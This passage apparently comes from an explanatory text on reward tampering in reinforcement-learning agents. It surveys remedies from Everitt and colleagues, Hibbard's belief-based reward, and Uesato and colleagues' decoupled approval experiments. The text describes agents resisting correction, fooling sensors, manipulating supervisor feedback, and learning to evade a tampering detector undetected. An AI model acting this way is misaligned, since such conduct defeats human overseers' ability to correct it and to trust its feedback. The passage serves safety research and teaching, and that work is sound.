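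To block the third route, designers can have the agent judge its plans by its current reward program. Switching to a program that gives higher rewards then does not by itself raise a plan's score. But the new program would still guide the agent's later actions, which affect the room. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current program, even from correction.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in their grid world of rocks and diamonds, where a program mistakenly rewards the agent for collecting rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects the program. An agent that considers how a changed program would affect its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its current program will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, and it gets the correction and collects diamonds.

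Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its readings. In the version of the grid world where the agent can paste fake diamonds onto its view, trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. To predict what it will see, the agent therefore has to keep track of the real diamonds, and a reward program that reads its beliefs can count them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that such agents need an accurate model of their environment. For an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, the inaccurate model is a more urgent problem than wireheading.

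The table lists the main remedies that Everitt and colleagues analyse. Their results also assume that nothing in the world reacts directly to the agent's reward program or beliefs. If others could inspect the reward program, for example, the agent might change the program to convince them that it will cooperate.

| The agent maximises | Removes the reason for | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by its present program, allowing for later changes | Making the program more generous | Resistance to correction, fooled sensors |
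| The same, ignoring later changes | Rewriting the program or resisting correction | Fooled sensors |
| The intended reward, inferred from what people tell it | Making people's feedback misleading | Pressure on people to reveal more, errors in the designers' model of how people give feedback |
| The reward program people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Steering people's feedback | Real corrections that the agent ignores because people wouldn't have made them in that case |
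| Reward computed from its beliefs | Fooling the sensors | Fakes that no later observation could expose, beliefs that the reward program misreads |

Designers can combine these remedies, for instance belief-based reward with a present program that ignores later changes. The approach in the last row has the same limit as φ. Training a model to predict observations does not reward it for representing a difference that no observation could reveal, so its beliefs can separate A from B but may not separate A from C. None of the remedies ensures that the reward program describes the right task.

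### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed and tested a training method based on a related idea. In the decoupled feedback described earlier, an agent in one place learns about the reward in another. Here, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score.

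Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. Working deserves a score of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. Under ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action is being scored, so tampering adds 5 on average to both scores. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5. The difference is still 1, so training reinforces working. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the expected update if it adds the same amount to every score that might arrive at that moment.

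They tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. Most of the agents received their feedback as a number represented by the distance between two blocks, so they could change the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
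| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, sent without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and the rate for decoupled approval was no higher. Most of the improvement came from approval itself. Agents trained on approval consider only the next score, so they don't set up later chances to tamper, but they still tampered when they came across a chance. MONA, the short-sighted training method described earlier, has the same strength and weakness. Decoupling addresses tampering that takes a single step.

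The detector's failure is evidence that training against a detector can teach a system to evade it. The detector had caught every episode of tampering by a separate, ordinary agent. But the agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval removes the incentive to seize the button or alter the wire if doing so raises all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues consider that condition too strong for many real settings. It fails for actions they call self-aggrandizing, which raise the score only when the supervisor is asked about those same actions. If tampering in the example added 10 only to scores for tampering, the averages would be 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and training would reinforce tampering again. A message that persuades the supervisor to approve of such messages could have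 this effect.

The method also needs accurate approval. In the experiment, the approval scores came from a network that had learned from the true reward, but a human supervisor would have to predict the results of actions that the agent may never take. A supervisor who doesn't know that an apricot is wax will approve a plan to put it on the plate, and decoupling can't correct the mistake because nobody has tampered with their answer.
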